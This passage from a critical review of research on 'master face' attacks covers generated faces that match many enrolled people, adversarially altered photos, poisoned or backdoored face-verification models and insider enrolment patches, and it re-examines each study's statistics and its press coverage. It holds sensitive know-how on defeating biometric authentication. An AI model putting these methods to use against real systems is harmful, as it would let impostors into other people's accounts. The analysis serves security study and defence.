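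The remaining search paired Inception (MS-Celeb) on LFW with DR-GAN on MOBIO. Its face failed in five cases where the faces from the two separate searches had succeeded, and succeeded in six new ones, mostly at low rates. It matched two of 42 and three of 58 people on MOBIO when tested with Inception (CASIA), a model the search had not used. The faces from the separate searches had matched nobody in that test.

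Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a search can use several models but should use only one database, because a search with two tends to optimize for the easier one at the expense of the other. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the databases from that of the models. The successful combination used one database and two models trained on largely the same photos, while both unsuccessful ones used two databases and two models trained on different photos. Nobody ran a search with one model and two databases, or with LFW alone and two models trained on different photos, so the failures could come from differences between the models as easily as from differences between the databases. Nguyen and colleagues also report only one search per setting, and because CMA-ES starts from random draws, a second run might give a different result.

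The paper states that all the tested systems are vulnerable, but it uses a generous definition of success, in which a master face's match rate only has to be higher than the ordinary false match rate. On MOBIO's development group, DR-GAN falsely matched 2.3 percent of ordinary impostor pairs, so a master face needed to match only one of the 42 people (2.4 percent) to succeed. The best result on MOBIO was 12.1 percent on DR-GAN, or seven of 58 people. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 6 to 23 percent.

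Each test collection also had its own thresholds, which can make a face match a larger share of people in one collection than in another. On the Inception (MS-Celeb) model, the face made with that model and MOBIO matched none of the 100 new people in MOBIO but 20.5 percent of those in IJB-A. The ordinary false match rate was at most 1 percent on MOBIO and 3.1 percent on IJB-A, so IJB-A's looser threshold probably explains part of the difference. Terhörst and colleagues later criticised this early work for its older recognition models and limited evaluation, and retested the attack on newer models.

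All eight master faces were male. Half showed old men, and the two made only with Inception (MS-Celeb) showed boys. Most faces in LFW and MOBIO are also male. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search on only the women in MOBIO, they got female master faces. They suggest that the boys appeared because celebrity photos include few children, leaving the model poor at telling children apart. One master face matched men and women of several ethnic groups, from children to the elderly, with and without glasses. The researchers attribute this to master faces lying in crowded regions of the embedding space.

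### Showing the faces to a camera

All these tests fed image files straight into the recognition model. An attacker at a phone or a door has to show the face to a camera, which is called a presentation attack. Printing or displaying an image changes its colours, adds glare and loses detail, so an attack that depended on exact pixel values might therefore fail.

Nguyen and colleagues took two master faces, one from the search with DR-GAN on LFW and the other from the successful combined search. They printed each on plain A4 paper and on photo paper, and displayed each on a 13-inch MacBook Pro. They photographed every version with an iPhone XR and a Canon 60D, roughly straight on and in normal room conditions. They then used the Inception (CASIA) and DR-GAN models to compare the photographs with the people in IJB-A. This gave 24 cases, one for each combination of face, display medium, camera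 and model.

Nguyen and colleagues count 19 of the 24 photographed versions as successful: all eight with plain paper, seven of eight with the screen and four of eight with photo paper, which reflects light. The match rates averaged 16.1 percent, against 17.4 percent for the original files. In eight cases the photographed version did better than the file, and they think the camera may have made the generated faces more like the real photographs in the collection. That is possible, but the percentages all fit a group of 112 enrolled faces, so most of those gains amount to three to five extra people. They also write that the iPhone pictures were more successful than the Canon ones, but their figures average 15.3 percent for the iPhone and 16.8 percent for the Canon.

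So a master face can survive printing and photographing with little loss, which makes sense if it works through its general appearance rather than fine pixel patterns. The experiment is weaker evidence of a practical threat. At the thresholds used, an ordinary impostor matched 10.1 percent of IJB-A on one model and 10.8 percent on the other, and the best photographed master face matched 20.5 percent, only about twice as much. None of the systems included software to detect a printed photo or a screen.

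## Nine faces for 42 to 64 percent of the people in LFW, 2021

In August 2021 Shmelkin and two colleagues at Tel Aviv University posted the paper that made master faces widely known. Like Nguyen's group, they used StyleGAN and an evolutionary search, but two of their three recognition models ran at a nominal false match rate of 1 in 1,000, more than twenty times stricter than in Nguyen's tests on LFW. They also looked for sets of faces that together match as many people as possible, and the best-known figures come from those sets. According to Terhörst and colleagues, the work won the Google Best Paper Award at the face and gesture recognition conference where it appeared that December.

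### Counting people instead of averaging similarity

Nguyen's search ranked each face by its average similarity to everyone in the collection. Shmelkin and colleagues went back to counting matches, as the fingerprint work had done:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z \sum_{x\in D} f\bigl(M(G(z)),\,M(x),\,\theta\bigr)$$

Here $G(z)$ is the face that StyleGAN makes from latent vector $z$, $M$ is the recognition model, and $D$ holds one photo of each person. The function $f$ is 1 if the two embeddings pass the match threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

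Counting matches can't distinguish between candidates that all score zero, but that was unlikely to be a problem here. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, an ordinary face should match about four of the 4,038 people used in the single-face searches, so candidates' scores differ from the start. At 1 in 100,000, it would match 0.04 people on average, and a whole round of 22 candidates would typically produce one match or none. The published method therefore depends on a fairly loose threshold or a much larger collection.

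The three recognition models were FaceNet, SphereFace (a 2017 model) and the one in Dlib, an open-source library. FaceNet and SphereFace were trained on the CASIA-WebFace dataset, represent each face as 512 numbers and compare faces by cosine similarity. Dlib's model uses 128 numbers and Euclidean distance. Shmelkin and colleagues set the thresholds of FaceNet and SphereFace for a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000. For Dlib, they used the library's recommended threshold, a distance of 0.6, and did not report its false match rate.

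None of these models was particularly strong by 2021 standards. The copy of FaceNet scored 99.05 percent on the standard LFW test, while the original was reported to score 99.63 percent in 2015. The copy therefore made about two and a half times as many errors.

### Searching in 512 dimensions

Nguyen's work used the optimiser CMA-ES, which learns its covariance matrix very slowly in 512 dimensions. Shmelkin and colleagues started instead from LM-MA-ES, the limited-memory matrix adaptation evolution strategy. Loshchilov, Glasmachers and Beyer designed it for problems with many dimensions and described it in *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization* (2017).

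LM-MA-ES replaces the matrix with a short list of directions in which the search has recently made progress. To draw a candidate, it takes a random step $d$ and adjusts it once for each stored direction $m_j$:

$$d \leftarrow (1-c_j)\,d + c_j\,m_j\,(m_j^{\mathsf T}d)$$

The first term shrinks the step slightly, and the second lengthens it along $m_j$, by more if the step already pointed that way. At 512 dimensions, the default is to store 22 directions, which takes 11,264 numbers instead of the 262,144 in a full matrix.

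The stored directions also cover different spans of past rounds. With the default settings and 22 candidates per round, the fastest-changing one mostly reflects the last 23 rounds, the next about 93 and the one after that about 370. Loshchilov and colleagues argue that this helps in high dimensions, where the usual learning rates are very small. Using these directions also reduces the computation per candidate from roughly $n^2$ to $n\log n$ for $n$ dimensions, but that probably mattered little here, since generating and embedding a face takes far more computation than drawing a latent vector.

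That cost is the reason for the paper's own addition, a small neural network called the success predictor. It looks only at the latent vector and estimates whether the resulting face would score well, before anyone generates the face. Each round goes as follows:

1. LM-MA-ES draws 1,000 latent vectors instead of 22.
2. The predictor gives each one a score between 0 and 1.
3. The program picks 22 of them at random, with higher scores making a vector likelier to be picked.
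4. StyleGAN generates those 22 faces, and the recognition model counts how many people each one matches.
5. LM-MA-ES updates its cloud from the 22 results, and the predictor trains on a memory of up to 5,000 recent candidates, in which the top 5 percent count as successes.

During the first 5 percent of the rounds, the predictor learns without filtering any candidates. If its accuracy on new candidates stays below 60 percent for 20 rounds, the program resets it and it starts learning again.

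If the code follows the paper's description, the predictor could influence the search only slightly in step 3. The paper describes turning the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. As the scores lie between 0 and 1, no vector is more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely to be picked as any other. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vectors are sure successes, and the predictor scores them 1 and the rest 0. The 22 picks would then include about three successes, compared with about one if the program picked at random.

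### One face, tested on new people

For single faces, Shmelkin and colleagues divided the 5,749 people in LFW into 4,038 for the search and 1,711 for testing. They ran every search method five times, evaluating 26,400 faces per run, and kept the face that matched the most people in the search group. They then tried it on the test group. This procedure is sound because the test group was not used to choose the face.

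The table gives results for five of the eleven methods. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of the search group that the face matched, and the second is the percentage of the test group it matched. Differential evolution is another family of evolutionary search.

| Search method | Dlib | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 5.8 / 4.7 | 9.7 / 9.9 | 7.6 / 6.8 |
| Differential evolution | 7.1 / 5.7 | 12.3 / 11.9 | 14.1 / 13.7 |
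| CMA-ES | 18.2 / 16.3 | 16.8 / 16.4 | 16.8 / 15.5 |
| LM-MA-ES | 18.3 / 18.0 | 17.1 / 17.0 | 17.4 / 17.0 |
| LM-MA-ES with success predictor | 22.4 / 21.6 | 17.4 / 16.6 | 17.5 / 17.6 |

I'd call the last row the strongest evidence in the paper.

A single generated face matched between a sixth and a fifth of the people not used in the search. On FaceNet and SphereFace, a stranger's photo should match about 0.1 percent of people, so the master faces matched about 170 times as many. Their match rate was almost as high for these new people as for the people used in the search.

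The success predictor clearly helped only on Dlib, where the face matched 369 people in the test group instead of 307. On FaceNet, the face matched six fewer people with the predictor than without it. With 1,711 people, each percentage has a margin of error of about two points, so the small gaps between the best methods mean little.

Most of the best faces looked old. Shmelkin and colleagues point out that white men over 60 are only the third most common group in LFW, but they vary less than the younger groups, so one face can match more of them. The best faces did not tend to have beards or glasses.

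### Why even random search did so well

Even with random search, the best faces matched 4.7 to 9.9 percent of new people. For FaceNet and SphereFace, the share was 70 to 100 times the nominal false match rate.

Part of the explanation is that "random search" takes the best of 26,400 random faces in each of five runs, or 132,000 faces in all. Its result is therefore a maximum, like Une's wolf attack probability, rather than an average.

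The luck of picking the best of many faces can't explain much of the gap, though. Suppose every generated face had the same independent 1-in-1,000 chance of matching each person. The luckiest of 132,000 faces would then match about 16 of the 4,038 people in the search group, or 0.4 percent. The best random face for FaceNet matched about 391. A merely lucky face would also match only about 0.1 percent of new people, but this one matched 9.9 percent. So some faces do match far more people than others, as Doddington's wolves did among voices. Shmelkin and colleagues also note anecdotally that the same few faces keep turning up among false matches.

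Two other causes may have contributed. The paper does not specify which pairs of photos were used to set the thresholds, so the actual false match rate on these LFW photos could be higher than 1 in 1,000. StyleGAN's faces may also match more people than real photographs do, just as random prints from the DeepMasterPrints generator matched more people than real fingerprints did. The average match rate of the random faces would have helped to show whether they do, but the paper reports only the highest rate.

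The full method, with its evolutionary search, beat random search by a factor of 4.6 on Dlib, 2.6 on SphereFace and only 1.7 on FaceNet. So on FaceNet, an attacker could get more than half the effect by generating many faces at random and keeping the best one. The paper doesn't compare these results with the best face from a large pool of real photographs, so it doesn't show how much the generator adds.

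### Removing people who already match

An attacker with several tries gains little from using similar master faces, because they would mostly match the same people. Shmelkin and colleagues therefore built their sets greedily. They found one master face, removed everyone it matched from the collection, and searched again among the remaining people.

This example has twelve people, numbered 1 to 12, and four possible faces. The table shows how many new people each face would match in each round.

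| Face | People it matches | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | – | – |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 3 | – |
| D | 9, 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The greedy method picks A, then C, then D, and matches ten of the twelve people. The three faces that match the most people individually are A, B and C, which together match only eight. The real procedure runs a new search in each round instead of choosing from a fixed list of faces. Greedy choice does not always find the best set, because the face that matches the most people at first may cover only parts of two groups that two other faces would have covered fully.

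The alternative was to sort the embeddings into nine clusters and search for one face per cluster. The number nine comes from the experiment in which nine cluster centres covered most of the collection, although those centres were embeddings and not usable images. The table below shows the share of the 5,749 people in LFW that each set of nine faces matched.

| Method | Dlib | FaceNet | SphereFace |
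|---|---|---|---|
| One face per cluster | 51.4% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Greedy search | 63.2% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| Greedy search with success predictor | 63.9% | 43.8% | 44.2% |

The greedy method helped most on Dlib, where it added 12 percentage points. It added two to three points on the other two models, and the success predictor added at most another two on any model. The low end of the often-quoted range of 42 to 64 percent is the result for FaceNet without the predictor, and the high end is the result for Dlib with it. The range for the complete method is 44 to 64 percent.

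### What the nine-face figures measure

Shmelkin and colleagues tested the single faces on a separate group of people, but not the sets of nine. They searched for the sets using all 5,749 people, then scored them on the same people, using the same photo of each. The sets therefore matched 42 to 64 percent of the people used in the search, and the paper doesn't report how well sets of nine match new people.

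It is hard to say how much this inflates the figures. The single faces lost less than one percentage point on new people, and if the sets lost the same proportion of their matches, Dlib's coverage would fall only from 64 to about 61 percent. The later faces in a set probably lose more. On FaceNet and SphereFace, the first face matches around 1,000 people and the other eight add an average of about 190 each, and a search for so few additional matches can rely more on chance features of particular photographs. Coverage of new people from LFW would probably be somewhat lower than the reported figures, but still well above what one face achieves. Neither experiment tests coverage of people unlike those in LFW.

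Each of the three models also had its own nine faces, made with that model and scored on it, and no single set worked on all three. Terhörst and colleagues, whose own tests on newer models soon gave very different results, acknowledge that the paper never claimed the faces would transfer to other models. The attacker in the Tel Aviv experiments had a working copy of the target's recognition model and could evaluate 26,400 faces per run before making a first real attempt.

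Such an attacker still needs nine tries to reach 42 to 64 percent. With only one try, the attacker would get in about 22 percent of the time on Dlib and 17 percent on the others, going by the single-face results.

For FaceNet and SphereFace, nine photos of strangers would match about 0.9 percent of people at the nominal false match rate, so 44 percent is nearly fifty times as many. The baseline for Dlib is harder to estimate. Its reported accuracy on the standard LFW test is 99.38 percent, or about 37 errors in 6,000 pairs, and 3,000 of those pairs show different people. If the 0.6 threshold produced that accuracy and every error was a false match, the false match rate would be 1.2 percent. Nine strangers could then match up to about 10 percent of people, and the nine Dlib faces would still match at least six times as many.

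Shmelkin and colleagues attribute Dlib's higher coverage to its shorter embeddings, which leave less room to keep people apart. A looser threshold could also raise coverage, but random search did worst on Dlib, which would be unexpected if its threshold were much looser.

The collection limits how far any of these results generalize. Labeled Faces in the Wild has very few children, very few people over 80, relatively few women, and few or no people from many ethnic groups, according to its home page. Its creators say they published it to help research, not to vet commercial products before deployment. The makers of a harder version, quoted on the same page, found almost all of the original's pairs of different people "quite easy to distinguish".

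### How the press reported it

The original abstract described "high coverage of the population (over 40%)", and many readers took the population to be people in general. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced that abstract on 6 August in *Using “Master Faces” to Bypass Face-Recognition Authenticating Systems* (2021), where he called the research fascinating and added no caveats. Vice's *Researchers Create 'Master Faces' to Bypass Facial Recognition* reported that the faces could impersonate "over 40 percent of the population in these systems". Gizmodo went further and wrote of a way to "bypass a large percentage of facial recognition systems", although the figure was a share of the people in one collection, not a share of systems. It also wrote that the study's claims were probably still unsettled.

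The trade press disagreed about what the result meant for its own industry. Biometric Update's *‘Master faces’ make authentication ‘extremely vulnerable’* reported the 42 to 64 percent as a share of one dataset, not of the public. But it called this a test dataset, although the search had used the same people. It also attributed the whole range to Dlib and suggested that the single-face result might make many current products obsolete. That was a lot to infer from three freely available research models, none of them tested inside a product.

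The most careful objections came from ID Tech Wire's *Researchers Claim Their ‘Master Faces’ Can Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (11 August 2021). Its writer, Eric Weiss, called the claim that nine faces could match 40 percent of the public "exaggerated at best". Only two of the nine faces were women and most were white men over 60, in a collection where women make up 22 percent. Weiss also noted that the three models were not commercial systems, and that products might have liveness detection, which checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. These objections hold up well against the paper, although Weiss was wrong to describe the three as the most accurate models on LFW. Nobody had yet tried the faces on other models, so the more basic problem of whether they would work on those models went largely unmentioned.

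Shmelkin and colleagues suggested in the paper that deepfake software could animate a master face so that it passes liveness detection, and left this for future work. Vice and Gizmodo both reported the untested suggestion. Shmelkin told Vice that the team also wanted to explore using master faces to protect existing systems.

Shmelkin and colleagues revised the paper on 10 August and again on 19 August. They had earlier claimed coverage of "the population", but in the abstract of the last version they claim coverage of "the LFW identities".

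## Altered photographs, poisoned models and rogue enrolment, 2021 to 2026

The master faces described so far all came from a generator, and the attacker had to accept whatever face the search produced, often an elderly man's. Between 2021 and 2026, other researchers made one face match many people by altering a real photograph, tampering with the recognition model's training, or adding a doctored face to the system's records. Some of these attacks match far more people than generated faces do, but most need access that a stranger at a login screen doesn't have.

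### An almost invisible change to a real photo

Amada, Liew and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition*, started from an ordinary photo and changed its pixels slightly until it matched many other people. The team worked at the Japanese company NEC. If $x_A$ is a photo of person A and $\nu$ is the change, the altered photo is $x'=x_A+\nu$, and the search tries to make this quantity small:

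$$F(x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{B}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x_B)\|_2\qquad\text{with}\qquad\|\nu\|_\infty<\xi$$

Here $\phi$ turns a photo into its embedding, and the sum runs over $n$ photos of other people, newly drawn at each step. The limit $\xi$ was 10/255, so no colour value could change by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The search follows the gradient through the recognition model, so the attacker needs the model itself. Like Nguyen and colleagues' score, $F$ rewards being close to people on average and does not count matches.

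The researchers tried four freely available models. The table gives the share of photos in LFW that matched after 5,000 steps, averaged over five altered photos. None of the people in these test photos had appeared in the search.

| Recognition model | Matched by the unaltered photo | Matched by the altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6.3% | 34% |
| VGG2 | 6.6% | 99% |
| SphereFace | 6.7% | 58% |
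| InsightFace | 5.7% | 25% |

On VGG2, one slightly altered photo matched practically everyone, but the thresholds were very loose. Amada and colleagues set them at the equal error rate, where an ordinary photo already matches about 6 percent of strangers, some sixty times the limit Frontex recommends. The paper gives no results for a stricter threshold. InsightFace, trained with the ArcFace method, was the most resistant. On it, one altered photo matched about as many people as five ordinary photos of strangers would.

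The altered photos matched new people as often as they matched the people used in the search. On SphereFace and InsightFace, all five photos ended with almost identical match rates, whichever face they started from. The search probably moved them towards the same central point in the embedding space.

The altered photos did not work on other models. The highest success rate was 10 percent, for photos made with InsightFace and tested on SphereFace. But SphereFace accepts 7 to 11 percent of unaltered photos of strangers at this threshold, depending on the collection, so the alterations made little or no difference.

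Amada and colleagues mainly had enrolment in mind. If a system stores the altered photo as the record for person A, many people can open A's account with their own undisguised faces. The comparison is symmetric, so the same image could also be used at login. Enrolment suits this kind of alteration better because an uploaded photo file keeps its exact pixel values, while a camera would blur or recolour them. For the trick to go unnoticed, A must still match the altered record, and the paper does not report how often that happens.

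### Nine versions of one chosen face

A single altered photo can reach only one point in the embedding space. In *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, three researchers at the University of Ottawa made sets of altered photos and allowed the attacker to choose whom to match and whom to avoid. For a set $X$ of attack images, a set $M$ of people to match and a set $D$ of people to avoid, the two goals are

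$$\max_X\ \bigl|\{m\in M:\ \exists x\in X,\ d(x,m)\le\theta\}\bigr|,\qquad \min_X\ \bigl|\{p\in D:\ \exists x\in X,\ d(x,p)\le\theta\}\bigr|$$

where $d$ is the distance between embeddings and $\theta$ the match threshold. With one person in $M$ and nobody in $D$, this is ordinary impersonation. With the attacker alone in $D$ and nobody in $M$, it is an attempt to avoid recognition. A master face attack puts as many people as possible in $M$ and leaves $D$ empty. The Ottawa team's example of why someone would want to avoid people is a lawyer whom a venue allegedly turned away after face recognition linked her to a firm suing its owner. She might want a photo that matches neither her own record nor a colleague's.

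The method has three steps:

1. Compute the embeddings of everyone in $M$ and sort them into as many clusters as there will be attack images.
2. For each cluster, search the embedding space for a point that is within the threshold of as many members as possible and of as few people in $D$ as possible.
3. Alter the chosen photo, following the gradient, until its embedding lies close to that point.

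Step 3 produces images, which Shmelkin and colleagues did not have for their nine cluster centres. Step 2 uses only embeddings, so it does not need to generate and check a face for every candidate.

Step 2 uses LM-MA-ES, the optimiser from the Tel Aviv work, with a score that combines the two earlier approaches. For a candidate point $x$ and a group of people $S$, the penalty is

$$\ell(x,S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\Bigl(0.99\cdot\mathbf 1[d(x,s)>\theta]+0.01\cdot d(x,s)\Bigr)$$

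The first term counts the people whom $x$ fails to match. The second adds a small amount based on distance, because the team found that the count alone gave the search too little guidance. The full score for cluster $M_i$ is $0.9\,\ell(x,M_i)-0.1\,\ell(x,D)$, and lower scores are better.

Nine versions of a photo of Albert Einstein, which look alike to a casual observer, together matched 58.5 percent of the 5,749 people in LFW. Nine versions of a second Einstein photo matched 57.3 percent. The comparable figure for generated faces is 43.8 percent. All three figures are for FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace, at a nominal false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

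The false match rate of 1 in 1,000 is uncertain because the Ottawa team set the threshold, a distance of 1.055 or an angle of about 64 degrees, using only 1,100 pairs of different people. That sample would contain about one false match, and the true rate could be as high as 0.5 percent. Even then, nine strangers would match no more than about 4 percent of people, so the attack clearly works on this model. Its lead over generated faces is harder to judge, since a slightly looser threshold could account for part of it. The rest probably comes from the freedom to change any pixel, which lets a photo reach points in the embedding space that StyleGAN's faces do not.

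The 2021 study tested its sets of nine images only on the people used to make them. The Ottawa team instead made ten versions of a photo using 2,500 people and also tested them on 2,500 others. Over five repetitions, these matched 60.2 percent of the first group and 56.9 percent of the second. So a set of images can match new people almost as well, at least on the same model and within LFW. With 80 images, the team matched more than 90 percent of the collection and took this as evidence that such systems are unsafe, though few systems would allow close to 80 tries.

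Avoiding people proved harder than matching them. When the team generated ten images to match 2,500 people and avoid 2,500 others, the images matched 51.2 percent of the first group and 43.4 percent of the second. Ten images made without these instructions match 56.9 percent of people who weren't used to make them, so trying to avoid the second group removed only about a quarter of the unwanted matches. With just 100 people to match, the images matched 65.3 percent of them and only 5.2 percent of the 2,500 to avoid.

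Many of the unwanted matches arise in step 3. In a test with 1,000 people to match and 500 to avoid, the points from step 2 matched 7.7 percent of the people to avoid, but the finished photos matched 30.2 percent. A photo's embedding lands only near its target point, and a small miss can bring unwanted people within the threshold. Increasing the required distance from them by 3 percent cut the share of unwanted people matched from 30.2 to 3.0 percent, but also cut the share of wanted people matched from 54.7 to 42.3 percent.

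The Ottawa researchers tested their images only on the model used to make them, and left other models and printed photos to future work. Printing could be a serious obstacle because Einstein's general appearance hardly changes between versions, so the images depend entirely on fine pixel changes. Nguyen's generated faces still worked when printed, probably because they relied on their general appearance.

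### Training a model to accept one face as everyone

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can plant a weakness instead of searching for one. A model with such a weakness, called a backdoor, works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) used a person's face as the trigger. Without a disguise, that person can pass as any user, including people who enrol after the attack.

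The system they attacked uses trained layers to compare embeddings instead of a fixed formula. It is a Siamese network, in which two identical networks each turn one photo into an embedding of 1,792 numbers. The system takes the absolute difference between each pair of corresponding numbers and passes the 1,792 differences to two further layers, trained to output the probability that the photos show the same person. A probability above 0.5 counts as a match.

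The attack changes the training examples, which are pairs of photos labelled "same" or "different". In a small share of the pairs, Guo and colleagues replaced one photo with a picture of the attacker and set the label to "same", whoever appeared in the other photo. They assumed an attacker with full control of training, such as a company that trains models for others. Each of the three researchers took a turn as the attacker, using ten photos of themselves for training and three others, taken with different cameras and in different light, for testing. The table shows the range of results on the 5,749 people in LFW, none of whom had appeared in training.

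| Poisoned pairs | Success with one try | Success with three tries | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 56–79% | 84–86% | 93.5–94.3% |
| 2% | 82–97% | 95–99% | 93.1–94.3% |
| 3% | 85–98% | 99% | 93.2–94.4% |

With 3 percent of the pairs poisoned, each attacker could pass as nearly anyone within three tries. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by at most about 1.4 percentage points, which a buyer might easily miss. Three tries helped less than they would have if the results were independent, because some users' photos matched none of the three pictures. With 1 percent of the pairs poisoned, the success rate within three tries for the first researcher's face was 84 percent, compared with the 98 percent expected from independent tries.

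This recognition system was weak by the standards of 2021, when good models exceeded 99 percent accuracy on the same LFW test. Its design matters even more, because a system that compares embeddings by cosine similarity has no trained decision layers to corrupt. Guo and colleagues froze the two networks that describe the faces and trained only the layers that decide whether they match. Those layers could, in effect, learn to output "same" whenever the differences showed signs of the attacker's face.

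### Where master face backdoors fail

In *SoK* (2025), Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues at the French company Thales and the research institute Inria tested whether a master face backdoor also works on models that compare embeddings. They used five network designs trained with ArcFace or similar methods. Their trigger was a pattern that anyone could wear or add to a photo, such as a small patch or a wave pattern across the face, rather than a particular person's face. The paper was accepted for a 2026 IEEE conference on secure machine learning.

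They tried two ways of making a face with the trigger match everyone else. In one, they added the trigger to 5 percent of the training images and shuffled the names on those images. In the other, they added it to 30 percent, kept the names, and gave the training formula an extra term that pulls embeddings with and without the trigger together:

$$L=L_{\text{face}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\bigl\|e_i^{\text{clean}}-e_j^{\text{trigger}}\bigr\|_2$$

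Neither way worked well. On LFW, a face with the trigger never matched more than 0.9 percent of other people, compared with 85 to 98 percent in the Siamese network at the highest poisoning rate. The highest rate across all seven test collections was 15.2 percent, from the least accurate of the five designs on a collection that pairs frontal photos with profiles. Without a backdoor, that design still got 7.7 percent of the pairs in this collection wrong, so ordinary errors may account for a good part of the 15.2 percent. None of the other four designs exceeded 6.3 percent on any collection.

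Le Roux and colleagues also used the models trained on shuffled names to compare different people who both had the trigger. These pairs matched between 95.5 and 100 percent of the time, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise the trigger but put all faces with it in one place, away from everyone else. Several of these models matched a face with the trigger to almost no ordinary faces. To match everyone, faces with the trigger would have to be close to all the other people at once, while the rest of the training formula pushes those people apart.

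The same behaviour allows a different attack, which Le Roux and colleagues call an all-to-one backdoor. If an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, anyone who wears it later will match the insider's record. The attack succeeded almost every time on all five designs when every poisoned training image was given the same name. The attacker did not need to control the training formula. In one design, the attack still worked on more than 99 percent of pairs when only 0.05 percent of the training images carried the trigger. At 0.01 percent it failed, with at most 4.2 percent of pairs matching. The network trained on batches of 1,024 images, so at that rate only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image, and the network apparently lost its response to the trigger between those batches.

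### One bad component in a whole system

The recognition model is only one of several networks in a complete system, and a trigger has to get past the others. Le Roux and colleagues built 20 systems, each with a face detector, an antispoofing network that looks for printed or replayed faces, and a recognition model. They defined an attack's survival rate as the product of three shares: faces the detector finds, found faces that pass antispoofing, and pairs of remaining faces that match. In one system with a backdoored recognition model, a small patch gave

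$$0.990\times0.205\times0.978\approx0.198$$

so an attack that worked 98 percent of the time on the recognition model alone worked 20 percent of the time in the system. With the wave pattern, which passed antispoofing far more often, the rate was 71 percent.

In that system, the most effective attack put the backdoor in the detector. When the trigger appeared in an image, the detector reported the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth as if the face were tilted by 30 degrees, so the next step rotated a face that was already straight. An untampered recognition model matched 98 percent of pairs of different people whose faces had been distorted in this way, and the overall survival rate was 93 percent.

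These rates are a poor guide to working products, though, because the untampered antispoofing networks rejected too many live faces to be usable. According to the paper's tables, the one in this system rejected 96 percent of ordinary live faces, and the other one in the study rejected 85 percent. In a physical test with ten volunteers and a beige sticky note as the trigger, about 70 percent of pairs got through when the photos came from the same day, but only about 20 percent when they came from different days.

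Le Roux and colleagues also tested a defence, based on the fact that networks trained from scratch learn a trigger much faster than they learn real people's faces. They removed the ten identities that the network learned fastest, one every 500 batches. The backdoor disappeared in all five designs within 3,000 batches, though the defence also removed nine harmless identities out of many thousands. This protects an organisation that trains its own model on data from elsewhere, but not a customer who buys a finished model.

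### An insider enrols a face for several people

Some attacks through enrolment work on a model that nobody has tampered with. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes one in which an insider enrols wearing a printed pattern, and anyone who later wears the pattern can pass as the insider. The paper reports tests on six models, five online services and three devices. When Le Roux and colleagues reimplemented the attack on their five untampered designs, 90 to 98 percent of the pairs that reached the recognition model matched. So an attacker may not need a backdoor, although the pattern is larger and more conspicuous than a small patch.

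In *UniID*, a 2024 paper from Zhejiang University in China, Wu, Cheng and colleagues removed the need for a disguise at login. Only the insider wears a printed patch, and only at enrolment. The patch moves the stored embedding towards the average embedding of a few chosen accomplices. If the stored embedding ends up within the match threshold of all of them, the accomplices and the insider can each match the insider's record with bare faces. The record in effect becomes a morph, but it isn't a master face in the full sense because it matches a small group of known people.

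The patch can move an embedding only a limited distance, so the choice of accomplices matters. The attack counts as successful when every accomplice matches. In a first test on the ArcFace-18 model, with one insider and random accomplices from LFW, it succeeded for 9 of 10 single accomplices, 10 of 45 pairs and 4 of 120 groups of three. Wu and colleagues then improved the patch and chose groups whose members resembled both the insider and one another, as measured by average cosine similarity. On the same model, this full attack succeeded for every pair and for 93 percent of groups of three.

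Across six models and two photo collections, the average success rate was 99 percent with one accomplice, 87 percent with two, 39 percent with five and 11 percent with ten. Success rates varied widely between models. With five accomplices from LFW, the attack succeeded 66 percent of the time on ArcFace-18 but only 5 percent on ArcFace-50, a deeper network trained on a much larger collection.

Those figures are for an insider who has full knowledge of the model and can choose accomplices from thousands of people, which few criminal groups could do. Wu and colleagues also tested systems they could not inspect. They designed the patch with 11 other models and hoped it would also work on the systems they were attacking. The digital version worked on the commercial products Face++ and ArcSoft 81 and 86 percent of the time, respectively, with one accomplice, 45 and 27 percent with two, and 20 and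 12 percent with three.

The researchers also tried printed patches on 20 volunteers. One accomplice got in 86 or 87 percent of the time, depending on the product, and two got in 41 or 47 percent of the time. With three or more, the rate was at most 2 percent. At 600 lux, about twice normal indoor light, the success rate fell to nearly 10 percent. So the realistic version of this attack gives one or two extra people access under the insider's name, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of matches in the master face studies.

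An insider could more easily wear a patch unnoticed if nobody supervised enrolment. Of 52 people whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, about 85 percent said that nobody had supervised their enrolment in a face recognition system, and about half had enrolled by uploading a photo at least some of the time. The survey was small and used volunteers, but it suggests that supervised enrolment would be an effective and fairly cheap defence. Software may be less reliable, since the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time with one accomplice when the researchers added detectors designed for adversarial patches to one model.

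### What access each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the recognition model | Earlier access to the target system | Shown at login | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated master face | Similarity scores or embeddings | None | A generated face | One face opens many accounts |
| Altered photo at login | The model itself, for gradients | None | An altered photo | One face, or a few versions of it, opens many accounts |
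| Altered photo at enrolment | The model itself, for gradients | One enrolment | Anyone's own face | Many people can open one account |
| Master face backdoor | Control of training | Supplying the model | The attacker's own face | One person opens nearly all accounts on a Siamese network, few on embedding models |
| All-to-one backdoor | Ability to add training images | An insider's enrolment | Any face with the trigger | Many people can open one account |
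| UniID | The model itself, or several substitutes | An insider's enrolment | An accomplice's own face | A few chosen people can open one account |

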